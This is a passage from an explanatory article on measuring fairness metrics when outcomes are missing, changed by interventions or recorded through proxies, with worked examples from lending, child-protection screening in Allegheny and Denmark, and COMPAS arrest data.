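
measured true positive rate = true positive rate × b ÷ (b + re) = true positive rate × [1 − re ÷ (b + re)].

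If the model overestimates repayment among rejected applicants, e is positive and the measured rate is too low. The same error distorts the rate more in a group with a high rejection rate or few repayers. In the example below, the overestimate is 10 percentage points in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 500 | 350 |
| Accepted and repaid | 450 | 300 |
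| Rejected, would have repaid | 150 | 100 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| Rejected, predicted to repay | 200 | 165 |
| Measured true positive rate | 69% | 65% |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly, but an auditor would report a gap of almost 5 points. The correction factor is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.65 = 0.92 for group A and 1 − 0.065 ÷ 0.465 = 0.86 for group B. A model can therefore be equally accurate about both groups' rejected applicants and still create a false gap.

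Errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose the lender had accepted only 240 of the 400 people in B who would repay, a true positive rate of 60 per cent. If the model labelled only half of the other 160 as people who would repay, the measured rate would be 240 ÷ 320 = 75 per cent, the same as the true rate in A. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to shrink the measured gap may exploit such errors and leave the true gap unchanged.

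They also prove how small the measured gap must be to guarantee a small true gap. Let v be the larger of the two groups' values of re ÷ (b + re). To guarantee a true gap of at most 5 points, both the measured gap and the difference between the groups' values must be at most (1 − v) × 2.5 points. In the example, v is 0.14, so the limit is about 2.1 points. The measured gap is 4.7 points and the values differ by 6.3 points, so the lender could not guarantee a true gap of at most 5 points, even though its true gap is zero.

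Nobody observes e, so the researchers bound it by weighting the model's errors on accepted applicants. The bound is tighter when there are more borrowers and looser when the weights are larger. In their tests, the weights were sometimes large enough to make the bound loose.

Their algorithm, SELLF, applies this by learning a lending rule and a repayment model together, with one penalty for the measured gap and another for large weights. The second penalty pushes it to accept some applicants of every kind. In the simulated market, Black and white applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. A borrower's score rises by one after a repayment and falls by one after a default.

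| Algorithm | True gap in true positive rates | Lender's reward (start = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Limits the gap, sees all true labels | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The paper's text gives 0.05 for SELLF, but either figure is close to what an algorithm with access to every label achieved. However, SELLF gave up about three fifths of the reward-seeking algorithm's gain in order to be fair. It added 246 units to the starting amount, while the reward-seeking algorithm added 625.

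In a second simulation, based on a Brazilian school exam, the gap was 0.27 for the reward-seeking algorithm and 0.04 for SELLF. In a third, based on COMPAS data, one variant of SELLF and one rival method reached a gap of exactly zero by refusing bail to everyone. The researchers trained each algorithm only once, so the results may partly reflect chance. Decisions in all three simulations depended only on recorded features, which again rules out private information.

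### When labels are few but missing at random

Missing labels are easier to handle when an auditor can choose which records to label. For example, a hospital may have a million records and enough money for doctors to label 200 of them. If it picks the 200 at random, the unlabelled records resemble the labelled ones, and any error in the estimated gap comes from the small sample, so labelling more records will reduce it. A lender has labels only for the applicants it accepted, and adding more accepted applicants won't remove the error that this selection causes.

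Even so, the number of labels required can be very large. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, consider two groups with true positive rates of 95 and 90 per cent. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the data, and a fifth of each group has label 1. An auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within 1 point needs at least 96,000 labels, of which only 3,840 would belong to members of the smaller group with label 1.

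Their method also uses the unlabelled records, for which the model's scores are available:

1. For each group, fit a curve to the labelled cases that turns the model's score into a probability that Y = 1. The groups' curves are separate but tied together statistically, so a group with few labels borrows information from the others.
2. Use the curve to give every unlabelled case a probability.
3. Calculate the metric from the real labels and these probabilities together.
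4. Repeat with many plausible versions of the curves, which gives a range for the gap as well as an estimate.

The researchers tested this by hiding most of the labels in standard datasets. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when estimating a neural network's gap in true positive rates with 200 labels.

| Data and groups | Labels only | Labels and unlabelled scores |
|---|---|---|
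| Adult, by sex | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| Bank marketing, by age | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| COMPAS reoffending, by sex | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| German credit, by age | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| German credit, by sex | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The method made the last estimate worse. The German credit test set has only 334 cases, so 200 labels cover most of it and the unlabelled cases add little information.

More generally, Ji and colleagues found that the method's ranges tended to be too narrow as the number of labels grew, probably because the true relationship between score and outcome doesn't follow the curve they chose. This is Gao and Gronsbell's main objection, because a precise but biased estimate can make people overconfident.

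Their own method avoids the problem by including the decision among the inputs used to predict labels, which makes the predicted probabilities add up correctly. If 20 of the 30 labelled people selected in a group have label 1, the predicted probabilities for those 30 will add up to almost exactly 20. The same holds for the labelled people who weren't selected. Individual predictions may be poor, but the true positive rate depends only on these two totals.

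None of this helps a lender directly, because it has no random sample of labels from the people it rejected. *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* (De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem closer to the lender's, in which the labelled cases are a biased sample but the auditor also has an unbiased sample without labels, such as the full set of applications.

They assume that people with each outcome come in several overlapping types. Repayers might include young professionals with short credit histories and retired homeowners with long ones. Selection can change only how common each type is among the labelled cases, not the distribution of features within a type. An algorithm estimates the mix of types in the labelled sample and in the full population, then weights the labelled cases so that their mix matches the population's.

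This allows for some private information. A loan officer may be unusually good at spotting repayers among young professionals, provided that her choices within that type don't depend on the recorded features. The method doesn't work for a type of repayer whom the lender never accepts, because no labelled case would represent that type. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues report better estimates on synthetic data, and applied the method to software that predicts which genetic variants cause disease. They name lending as a field where suitable unlabelled data exist, but did not test the method there.

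### Limits on what the loan officer knows

A lender that suspects private information can put a limit on how much it matters and calculate the range of results within that limit. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy develop this approach in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. For applicants with the same recorded features x, the analyst states limits for the difference

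P(Y = 1 | D = 0, x) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1, x),

which is how much more or less often rejected applicants would repay than accepted ones. Setting both limits to zero restores the usual assumption. A limit of −20 points allows for a loan officer whose rejected applicants would repay up to 20 points less often than borrowers with the same records.

The table applies this to the lender with groups A and B, on the assumption that the true share of repayers among rejected applicants is no higher than the model's prediction and may be lower by a stated amount.

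| Possible shortfall | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 65% | 5 points |
| Up to 10 points | 69–75% | 65–75% | −6 to 10 points |
| Up to 20 points | 69–82% | 65–90% | −20 to 17 points |

The true values are 75 per cent in both groups and a gap of zero. The last two rows include these values, but the first row, which most reports would print, does not.

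The analyst can also calculate how much private information it would take to make the gap disappear, which the paper calls the breakdown level. Here, the gap could be zero if the model were right about A and overestimated repayment in B by about 5 points. If loan officers plausibly know that much more about applicants in B, the lender shouldn't conclude that it treats B worse.

For a rule that the lender has never used, missing outcomes affect both the numerator and the denominator of the true positive rate. Let S be the number of repayers the rule would accept and R the number it would reject. The true positive rate is S ÷ (S + R), which rises with S and falls with R. The upper bound therefore comes from setting repayment as high as the limits allow among people the rule would accept and as low as they allow among those it would reject. The reverse gives the lower bound.

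An analyst can base the limits on a related outcome that the lender can see for all applicants, such as whether they defaulted on other credit, or on random assignment of cases to decision-makers, as in bail. An analyst can also try several limits. Limits on outcomes are easier to discuss than limits on how hidden facts influenced past decisions, because a loan often results from several choices by the bank and one by the applicant.

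The paper applies the method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. If private information is ignored, a benchmark credit score appears to predict default more accurately for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. The researchers calculated how much private information it would take to remove this difference. They also found that changing the limits changed which applicants counted as high risks, so the choice of limits could affect both who gets a loan and the audit's conclusions.

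### Lending to some applicants at random

A lender could solve much of this problem by using a lottery to accept a few of the applicants it would normally reject. The loan officer's opinion then doesn't affect who is offered these loans, and the lender knows every applicant's chance of acceptance because it set that chance. Some winners may still turn the loan down, in which case who borrows would again depend partly on what applicants privately know about themselves.

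In *Fair decisions despite imperfect predictions* (2020), Kilbertus and colleagues argued for accepting some applicants at random. As Valdrighi and colleagues summarise it, a lender that learns only from the people its current rule accepts can get stuck with a rule that is less profitable and less fair than it could be, and accepting some people at random lets it move to a better one.

Suppose the lender in the example lends to a random 5 per cent of the people it rejected, which is 25 in A and 32 in B, and that 8 and 5 of them repay. Using Wilson intervals for the two repayment rates, we get a true positive rate between 64 and 84 per cent in A and between 59 and 87 per cent in B. These ranges are too wide to be much use, and 44 of the 57 loans have defaulted. A lender with forty times as many applicants could estimate each true positive rate to within about 3 percentage points in the same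 way, but roughly 1,800 of the loans would default.

The lottery would also harm borrowers who default, because a default damages their credit record. In this example, about 70 per cent of the lottery winners in A and 85 per cent of those in B would default. The lottery would therefore do more harm per loan to B, although it was meant to check whether the lender treats B fairly. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that trying out a rule to learn from it may not be feasible where the consequences are serious.

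A lender can reduce the harm by holding the lottery only among applicants near the cutoff. Valdrighi and colleagues tested something similar, a version of SELLF that rejects anyone whose chance of acceptance would otherwise be below 25 per cent. Its true gap was 0.05, and its reward was 1,326, higher than the full version's.

The lender would still have no repayment outcomes for the people it excluded from the lottery, but it could put bounds on how much they affect the true positive rate. Suppose 200 of the 500 rejected applicants in A were near the cutoff, and a large enough lottery shows that 110 of them would have repaid. If the other 300 would repay at a rate of at most 55 per cent, they include between 0 and 165 repayers. The true positive rate in A is then between 62 and 80 per cent, compared with a range of 47 to 100 per cent based on the lender's records alone.

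## Child-protection calls, where the decision changes the outcome

When someone calls a hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a child-protection worker decides whether to investigate the family. The agency can look up what later happened to every child in its files, which a lender cannot do for rejected applicants. Its data still do not show what would have happened under the other decision, and an investigation can change what happens to the child. If it prevents harm, the file contains an investigation and no harm, just as it would if the child had never been in danger.

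### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Suppose an agency receives calls about 1,000 families in each of two groups, and investigates the 100 in each group that its screening tool flags. In each group, without an investigation, a child would come to harm in 80 of the 100 flagged families and 20 of the other 900, so the tool is equally accurate in both. But investigations prevent harm in 60 per cent of those 80 families in group A and only 20 per cent in group B, perhaps because A has better services nearby.

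| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, harm without investigation | 80 | 80 |
| Harm prevented | 48 | 16 |
| Investigated, harm recorded | 32 | 64 |
| Investigated, no harm recorded | 68 | 36 |
| Not investigated, harm recorded | 20 | 20 |
| Not investigated, no harm recorded | 880 | 880 |
| Precision, from the records | 32% | 64% |
| True positive rate, from the records | 62% | 76% |
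| False positive rate, from the records | 7.2% | 3.9% |

If the auditor could count the families in which harm would have occurred without an investigation, both groups would have a precision of 80 per cent, a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 2.2 per cent. In the recorded outcomes, the true positive rates differ by about 15 percentage points, and the tool looks worse in A because the agency prevents more harm there.

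A model trained on these records would make the same mistake. It would learn that families like those flagged in A come to harm half as often as those flagged in B, and would rank them lower. The agency would then investigate fewer of the families it is best at helping.

### Restating the metrics

Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Y(0) is what would happen to a child if the agency did not investigate, and Y(1) is what would happen if it did. The records contain Y(0) for uninvestigated families and Y(1) for investigated ones, but never both for the same family. The bail study also used a potential outcome, misconduct if released, but a detained defendant's outcome was missing. An investigated family does have a recorded outcome, but it is Y(1), and the evaluation needs Y(0).

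As in the bail section, T = 1 means that the tool flags a case and D is the human decision, which may differ. Counterfactual equal opportunity requires the tool to flag equal shares of the children who would come to harm without an investigation:

P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1, A = 0) = P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1, A = 1)

Counterfactual equalised odds requires the same for children who would be safe without one:

P(T = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = 0) = P(T = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

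Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) proposed these versions of the metrics in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. They use "counterfactual" to refer to a different decision about the same child. Other researchers use the word for definitions based on what would have happened if the person had belonged to another race or sex. Coston and colleagues think those definitions can cause harm here. For example, a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her teachers neglected her needs a tutor, even if she might not have needed one had she been a boy.

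A tool can satisfy equalised odds on recorded outcomes and still miss people who need help. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) illustrates this with a school that assigns tutors. Among students who would fail without a tutor, the school already tutors 60 per cent of the minority group and 40 per cent of the majority group. A new tool flags 80 per cent of recorded failures and 10 per cent of recorded passes in each group, so it satisfies equalised odds on the records.

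But students who passed only because they had a tutor are recorded as passes, and the tool flags only 10 per cent of students like them. If tutoring always works, the tool flags 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38 per cent of the minority students who need a tutor and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52 per cent of the majority students who do. If the school followed the tool, the share of minority students in need who get a tutor would fall from 60 to 38 per cent.

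Coston and colleagues prove that equalised odds on recorded outcomes implies counterfactual equalised odds only if several differences between the groups cancel out. The differences are certain to cancel if, among other conditions, the groups have equal base rates and equal chances of intervention, but this is unlikely where people worry about fairness.

### Combining a prediction with a weight

To estimate the counterfactual rates, Coston and colleagues combine the two methods that lenders can use for rejected applicants, predicting the missing outcomes and weighting the known ones. They need two models:

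- m(x) is the predicted probability of harm without an investigation for a call with recorded features x. The researchers fit this model to uninvestigated calls.
- e(x) is the estimated probability that the agency leaves such a call uninvestigated.

Every call then gets an estimate of Y(0):

estimate = m(x), if the agency investigated

estimate = m(x) + (Y − m(x)) ÷ e(x), if it did not

The second line corrects the prediction by the error it made on a call whose Y(0) is known, and gives that error extra weight to cover similar calls that the agency investigated. The rest is addition:

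counterfactual true positive rate = sum of the estimates for flagged calls ÷ sum of the estimates for all calls.

For the false positive rate, one minus the estimate takes the estimate's place in both sums.

Suppose 100 calls have identical records. The agency leaves 25 of them uninvestigated, and harm follows in 15 of those 25. If the other 75 calls carry the same risk, harm would follow in 60 of the 100 if the agency investigated none of them. The correct values are therefore m = 0.60 for the rate of harm without investigation and e = 0.25 for the share of calls left uninvestigated.

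| m(x) | e(x) | Sum of predictions | Correction | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (right) | 0.25 (right) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.50 (wrong) | 0.25 (right) | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.60 (right) | 0.50 (wrong) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.50 (wrong) | 0.50 (wrong) | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The estimate is right if either model is right, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. Even when both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate.

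Like predicting rejected applicants' repayments, the method assumes that every kind of call has some chance of going uninvestigated and that the records include everything that influences both the worker's decision and the child's risk. It also assumes that one family's investigation doesn't affect another family's outcome. Coston and colleagues find the assumption about the records reasonable because the data include most of what hotline workers use. If the records omit something that influences both, such as panic in a caller's voice, both models could be wrong in ways that double robustness doesn't fix.

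### What changed in the Allegheny data

Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 hotline calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with over 1,000 features. They set Y = 1 if someone reported the child again within six months. They trained a conventional model on the recorded outcomes of all calls and a counterfactual model on only the uninvestigated calls, then evaluated both in three ways.

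| Outcomes used in the evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | The conventional model looks better |
| Outcomes of uninvestigated calls only | The models look about equally good |
| Doubly robust estimates for all calls | The counterfactual model is better |

The choice of evaluation method also changed the conclusions about race. The researchers checked calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks matched actual rates of repeat reports. Measured against recorded outcomes, the counterfactual model was poorly calibrated by race, because the agency had investigated Black families more often and the investigations had reduced later reports. Under the doubly robust evaluation, the counterfactual model was well calibrated for both Black and white children, while the conventional model underestimated risk for both.

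This evaluation could unfairly favour the counterfactual model, because the evaluation and the model rely on the same assumption about what the records contain. The researchers therefore also looked at children whom the county had later placed outside their homes. If each model flagged half of all calls, as the county's workers did, the conventional model would miss nearly half of these children and the counterfactual model would miss 27 per cent. The conventional model did slightly worse than chance at ranking placed children above others. These results support the counterfactual model, assuming that social workers were good at deciding whom to place.

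### Adjusting a tool to meet the restated criterion

Mishler and colleagues developed a method for correcting an existing tool without access to its internal workings. The method changes some of the tool's flags at random, with probabilities that depend only on the person's group and original flag. It sets these probabilities to produce the fewest errors, or the lowest weighted total if some errors matter more, while keeping the gaps in counterfactual error rates below a chosen limit. It uses doubly robust estimates of the error rates.

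The researchers tried it on the COMPAS data, with a limit of 5 points. They counted defendants who left jail within three days as released, and defined Y(0) as reoffending if released. The solution changes 9 per cent of Black defendants' high-risk labels to low-risk, and 23 per cent of white defendants' low-risk labels to high-risk.

| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
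|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43% | 39% | 24% | 42% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 36% | 53% | 41% |

The overall error rate rises only from 36 to 39 per cent. But the gap in false positive rates narrows mostly because more harmless white defendants are labelled dangerous, and a defendant could reasonably object to a high-risk label assigned at random. Mishler and colleagues offer the analysis as an illustration and draw no strong conclusions about COMPAS.

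On the Allegheny calls, the method showed another weakness, which is that some settings made the adjusted tool useless for screening. The original tool flagged the riskiest quarter of calls and already had small racial gaps, of about 2 points in false positive rates and 9 points (margin of error 8) in false negative rates. The researchers set a limit of 1 point. When they counted a false positive as more than 1.5 times as bad as a false negative, the adjusted tool flagged almost nobody. When they counted a false negative as more than twice as bad, it flagged everyone. Flagging nobody or everyone satisfies counterfactual equalised odds exactly, but it doesn't distinguish between calls. The method could use only the group and the original flag, so the researchers recommend building fairness into a new model from the start where possible.

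### Children at risk, or children an investigation would help

So far, a flag has counted as correct if the family would come to harm without an investigation. Alternatively, it could count as correct only if the investigation would prevent that harm. In the example at the start of this section, 80 flagged families in each group are at risk, but the investigation helps 48 in A and 16 in B. The tool is equally good at finding families at risk in both groups, but three times as good in A at finding families the agency can help.

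For hotline calls, there is a strong case for selecting by risk. Agencies have a duty to respond when a child is in danger, whatever their chance of success. Selecting by benefit would also move investigations away from B because its services work badly, when it would be better to improve them. But *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a screening tool, notes that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic. It is hard to justify imposing one on a family that will gain nothing from it. For a voluntary programme with few places, such as job training, benefit seems the better criterion.

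It is also much harder to audit. A person benefits if the outcome would be bad without the programme and good with it, so the label depends on both potential outcomes, and nobody can observe both. Even a randomised trial doesn't solve this. Suppose a trial finds that 50 per cent of people who receive training get a job, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't. The results would be the same whether training helped 10 per cent of people and hurt nobody, or helped 50 per cent and prevented another 40 per cent from getting a job they would otherwise have found.

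### Bounds on who benefits

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, show what an auditor can still learn. If the programme never makes anyone's outcome worse, an assumption called monotonicity, the average effect equals the share of people it helps. For each group,

true positive rate = selection rate × average effect among the selected ÷ average effect in the whole group.

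This is the same base-rate identity, with average effects replacing precision and the base rate. A trial can estimate both effects if it includes the kinds of people the rule would select and the kinds it would not.

Suppose a rule selects 200 people from a group of 1,000. Training raises employment by 20 percentage points among people like the 200 and by 5 percentage points among people like the other 800. Under monotonicity, training would help 40 of the 200 and 40 of the 800, so the rule's true positive rate is 50 per cent.

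Nobody can check monotonicity, so Kallus and Zhou allow it to fail by stated amounts. If the training would leave some people without a job they would otherwise have had, it must help more people than the average effect suggests, because the average subtracts the losses from the gains. The upper bound comes from assuming all the losses are among the people selected, and the lower bound from assuming they are all among the rest.

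| Largest share whom training could hurt | Helped, selected | Helped, not selected | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 2% | 40–44 | 40–56 | 42–52% |
| 5% | 40–50 | 40–80 | 33–56% |

To bound the gap between two groups, the auditor subtracts the second group's upper bound from the first group's lower bound to get the low end, and the second group's lower bound from the first group's upper bound to get the high end. Kallus and Zhou prove that these bounds are as narrow as the data and the stated limit allow.

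They applied the method to a French trial in which about 7,950 jobseekers were in either a public job-training programme or a control group. The programme raised employment by only 2.3 points on average. The bounds on the true positive rate are therefore wide, because if training hurt even 2 per cent of people, the share it helped would almost double, to 4.3 per cent. Rules that gave training to those with the largest predicted effects had little or no gap in true positive rates by nationality or sex. The gap by age was as large as 10 points, with jobseekers aged 26 and over less likely to get training that would help them. Among jobseekers who wouldn't benefit, women were also less likely than others to be given a place.

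Monotonicity is plausible for job training, which at worst usually wastes someone's time. It is much less plausible for child-protection investigations, which can frighten a family away from services or lead to a child being removed unnecessarily. An auditor using the benefit criterion there would have to allow for a substantial share of harmed families, which would widen the bounds.

### The Allegheny tool and its label

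Allegheny County has used a predictive tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, on child-protection calls since August 2016. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, which workers consider alongside what the caller tells them. The tool applies to reports of problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's substance use, where Pennsylvania law lets the county choose whether to investigate. The county must investigate all reports of physical or sexual abuse.

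The first version of Allegheny County's screening tool predicted both another report and removal from the home, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Later versions, beginning with the second in December 2018 (Allegheny County, 2019), predict only whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The county stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

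Coston and colleagues used repeat reports as their label instead of removal, which the county uses. The county observes removal only for families under investigation, so it can't show what would have happened without one. Repeat reports can, because they can be observed for every family, but they depend on whether a neighbour or teacher calls. Removal is the more serious outcome, though neither label measures harm directly.

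Such tools are commonly trained to predict removal. *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models* (Dinh, 2021) examines another American tool, which scores children at birth. Its developers chose removals because they had no usable data on abuse itself, deaths were too rare to train on, and removals gave the most accurate predictions. But if an agency is bad at finding children in danger, a model that predicts its removals will learn the agency's mistakes. If the agency removes Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, correctly predicting a needless removal will also count as a success for the model.

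The county hides the score from investigators, which limits one source of error because a high score can't directly influence the decision to remove a child. The score can still influence removal indirectly. A score of 18 or more sets the default to "investigate" if a child under 16 lives in the household, and an investigation is usually the first step towards removal. Supervisors often override the default.

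### Fairness evaluations in Allegheny

The county commissioned two evaluations from researchers at Stanford. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) measured accuracy as the share of investigated children whose cases led to further action and the share of uninvestigated children whom nobody reported again within two months. Like precision, these shares are calculated among children who received the same decision, so they don't show how many of the children in danger the county investigated.

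Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises the second evaluation alongside an independent study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Both compared the periods before and after the county introduced the tool.

| Reduction in the gap between Black and white children | Second Stanford evaluation | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 32% | 46% |
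| Cases opened | 92% | 91% |
| Removals | 100% | 73% |

All three of Rittenhouse and colleagues' results were statistically significant, but in the Stanford evaluation only the result for cases opened was significant. The Stanford team also looked at abuse reports that the county must investigate, for which the tool isn't used. The gap in cases opened shrank by only 15 per cent for those reports, which makes it more likely that the tool, or the policies introduced with it, caused the larger reduction where the tool was used. The later period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that.

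These results are encouraging about how the county treats families, but they don't measure true or false positive rates. A smaller gap in investigations could mean that the county investigates fewer Black families whose children are safe, or that it misses more Black children in danger. Some comparisons hold the tool's score fixed, which helps only to the extent that the score is equally accurate for both groups. *Better Together* has the advantage of being an experiment. In it, giving workers access to a tool reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low risk scores, and may have removed it, though the estimates are imprecise.

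Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that the Allegheny tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers did. This is compatible with the county's findings, because the county compared workers with the tool to workers without it, while Stapleton and colleagues compared the tool alone to workers who used it. Workers using the tool could reduce the gap even if the tool alone would widen it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also found no difference in workers' willingness to follow the tool of a kind that would have made existing racial injustice worse.

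A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. Those differences alone do not show that the tool violates either standard or counterfactual equalised odds.

The tool is still in use, according to Allegheny County DHS's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A parent who reads that description would not learn that the label, as the county has described it elsewhere, is a court-ordered removal.

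### The Danish tool

Danish researchers modeled their Decision Support tool on Allegheny's and tested it on 208 cases in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring from November 2018 to February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara audited the tool in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), after obtaining its formula through a freedom-of-information request.

The developers trained the model on about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They labelled a child as maltreated if any of three things happened within six months of a report:

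- The authorities placed the child outside the home.
- They received a severe report, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse, a parent's substance abuse or a crime by the child.
- They started a preventive measure, a legal category that runs from practical help for the family to a place in a youth club.

The last of these makes the label very broad, although the auditors couldn't determine whether the developers used every kind of measure. The label may also track poverty, since a family that pays for its own help never appears in the data.

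With this label, the authorities' response can turn a false alarm into a recorded success, which is the opposite of the opening example, where an investigation turned correct alarms into recorded false ones. Suppose the tool gives high scores to 100 children, of whom 30 are in danger, and the scores lead social workers to start preventive measures for those 30 and for 50 of the others. Recorded precision would be 80 per cent instead of 30. Hansen and colleagues call this self-validation. The pilot suggests this is a real risk, because social workers changed their own risk rating in 21 per cent of cases after seeing the tool's. One raised a 16-year-old's rating from 4 to 8 after the tool gave a 10.

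The auditors never got the training data, so they couldn't calculate error rates for any group. Instead, they entered invented cases into the formula and changed one fact at a time. A 17-year-old with no reports scored 8 out of 10, while a newborn whose parents had been reported for substance abuse scored 6. Before the formula's result is converted to the ten-point scale, each year of age adds about 0.011, and a first report of physical or sexual abuse adds about 0.19. Being 17 years older therefore raises the result by roughly as much as a first report of abuse. In the pilot, a two-year-old with a report of suspected neglect scored 1, but the social worker's own rating was 9, and the social worker kept it.

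This shows that the tool treats otherwise identical children differently by age, but not what its true positive rate is for either age group. Better access to the data might not have been enough to measure those rates accurately. Young children are less able to tell anyone about abuse, so the records probably miss more of the harm done to them, and a true positive rate based on those records would be too high for the youngest.

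Hansen and colleagues advise against using the tool. Its developers have since built a new version with a different prediction method and planned to test it in more municipalities. Independent legal experts questioned whether testing it on real cases was lawful, and as of the 2024 audit the developers had paused further pilots. The developers report that the new model is unbiased by sex and ethnicity, but Hansen and colleagues found no published evidence for this. The developers acknowledge that its predictions are heavily skewed by social class.

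## Arrests and health spending used in place of the true label

The Allegheny tool predicts court-ordered removals because nobody has a reliable record of which children come to harm. Arrests and medical bills are also common stand-ins for facts that nobody records. A proxy label usually exists for everyone in the data, so an auditor can fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix and calculate equal opportunity and equalised odds. But these rates describe the proxy and, as with the council's referrals, can mislead if the proxy works better for one group than for another.

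### The label behind the COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's 2016 analysis, which found that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, counted people as not reoffending if the records showed no new arrest or charge. A high-scoring defendant who committed a burglary that the police never solved would therefore count as a false positive.

This matters for the comparison only if the police miss different shares of Black and white offenders. The evidence for that varies by type of crime, according to Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. The limited research on violent crime suggests that police practices don't explain much of the racial difference in arrests. An offender's chance of arrest is more likely to differ by race for less serious offences, which make up most arrests. In surveys, white people are at least as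 likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

An invented example shows how such a difference affects the metrics. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders and 120 of the other 600 people, so both groups have a true positive rate of 60 per cent, a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a precision of 67 per cent. The police arrest 80 per cent of the reoffenders in A but 50 per cent in B.

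The table gives two versions of B. With even detection, police are equally likely to arrest flagged and unflagged reoffenders. With uneven detection, they arrest 60 per cent of flagged reoffenders and 35 per cent of unflagged ones, perhaps because they watch people with long records more closely, and the tool also tends to flag those people.

| | Group A | Group B, even detection | Group B, uneven detection |
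|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested | 192 | 120 | 144 |
| Flagged, not arrested | 168 | 240 | 216 |
| Not flagged, arrested | 128 | 80 | 56 |
| Not flagged, not arrested | 512 | 560 | 584 |
| Apparent true positive rate | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| Apparent precision | 53% | 33% | 40% |

With even detection, the true positive rate is correct in both groups, because the arrested reoffenders are a representative sample of all reoffenders. The false positive rate is too high in both, and more so in B, because flagged reoffenders the police missed count as false positives. With uneven detection, the true positive rate in B is also too high. An auditor using arrests would conclude that the tool violates equalised odds, although it treats the two groups identically.

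In this example, the group with more undetected offending appears to have the higher false positive rate. If the police miss more white offenders than Black ones, the recorded false positive rate for white defendants may be too high, and the true racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates may be wider than ProPublica reported.

### A range for undetected offending

Fogliato and colleagues work out how far the true rates could be from the recorded ones. They make two simplifying assumptions, which they admit are implausible: that the police never arrest an innocent person, and that the records for Black defendants are correct. (They also show how to drop the second.) All the errors then come from white defendants who reoffended without being arrested. Let

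- α be the share of all white defendants who did so;
- α₁ be the share of all white defendants who did so and had a high score.

The researchers move these people from the "not arrested" cells of the confusion matrix to the "reoffended" cells. With TP, FP, FN and TN standing for the recorded cells as shares of the group,

true positive rate = (TP + α₁) ÷ (TP + FN + α)

false positive rate = (FP − α₁) ÷ (FP + TN − α)

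precision = (TP + α₁) ÷ (TP + FP)

For a given α, the only unknown is α₁. The ends of each range come from assuming that none of the hidden reoffenders had a high score (α₁ = 0) or that all of them did (α₁ = α). These extremes are unlikely, but the data can't rule them out.

About 39 per cent of white defendants in the COMPAS data were rearrested. Fogliato and colleagues consider α = 12 per cent, which would raise the white reoffending rate to roughly the rate recorded for Black defendants. The table applies their formulas to ProPublica's published figures. These differ slightly from those in the Stanford course because the samples were filtered differently.

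| White defendants | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 52% | 23% | 59% |
| No hidden reoffenders had high scores | 40% | 29% | 59% |
| 34% of them did, as among all white defendants | 48% | 20% | 71% |
| 52% of them did, as among rearrested white defendants | 52% | 16% | 77% |
| All of them did | 63% | 4% | 94% |
| *Black defendants, as recorded* | *72%* | *45%* | *63%* |

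### Which COMPAS findings survive

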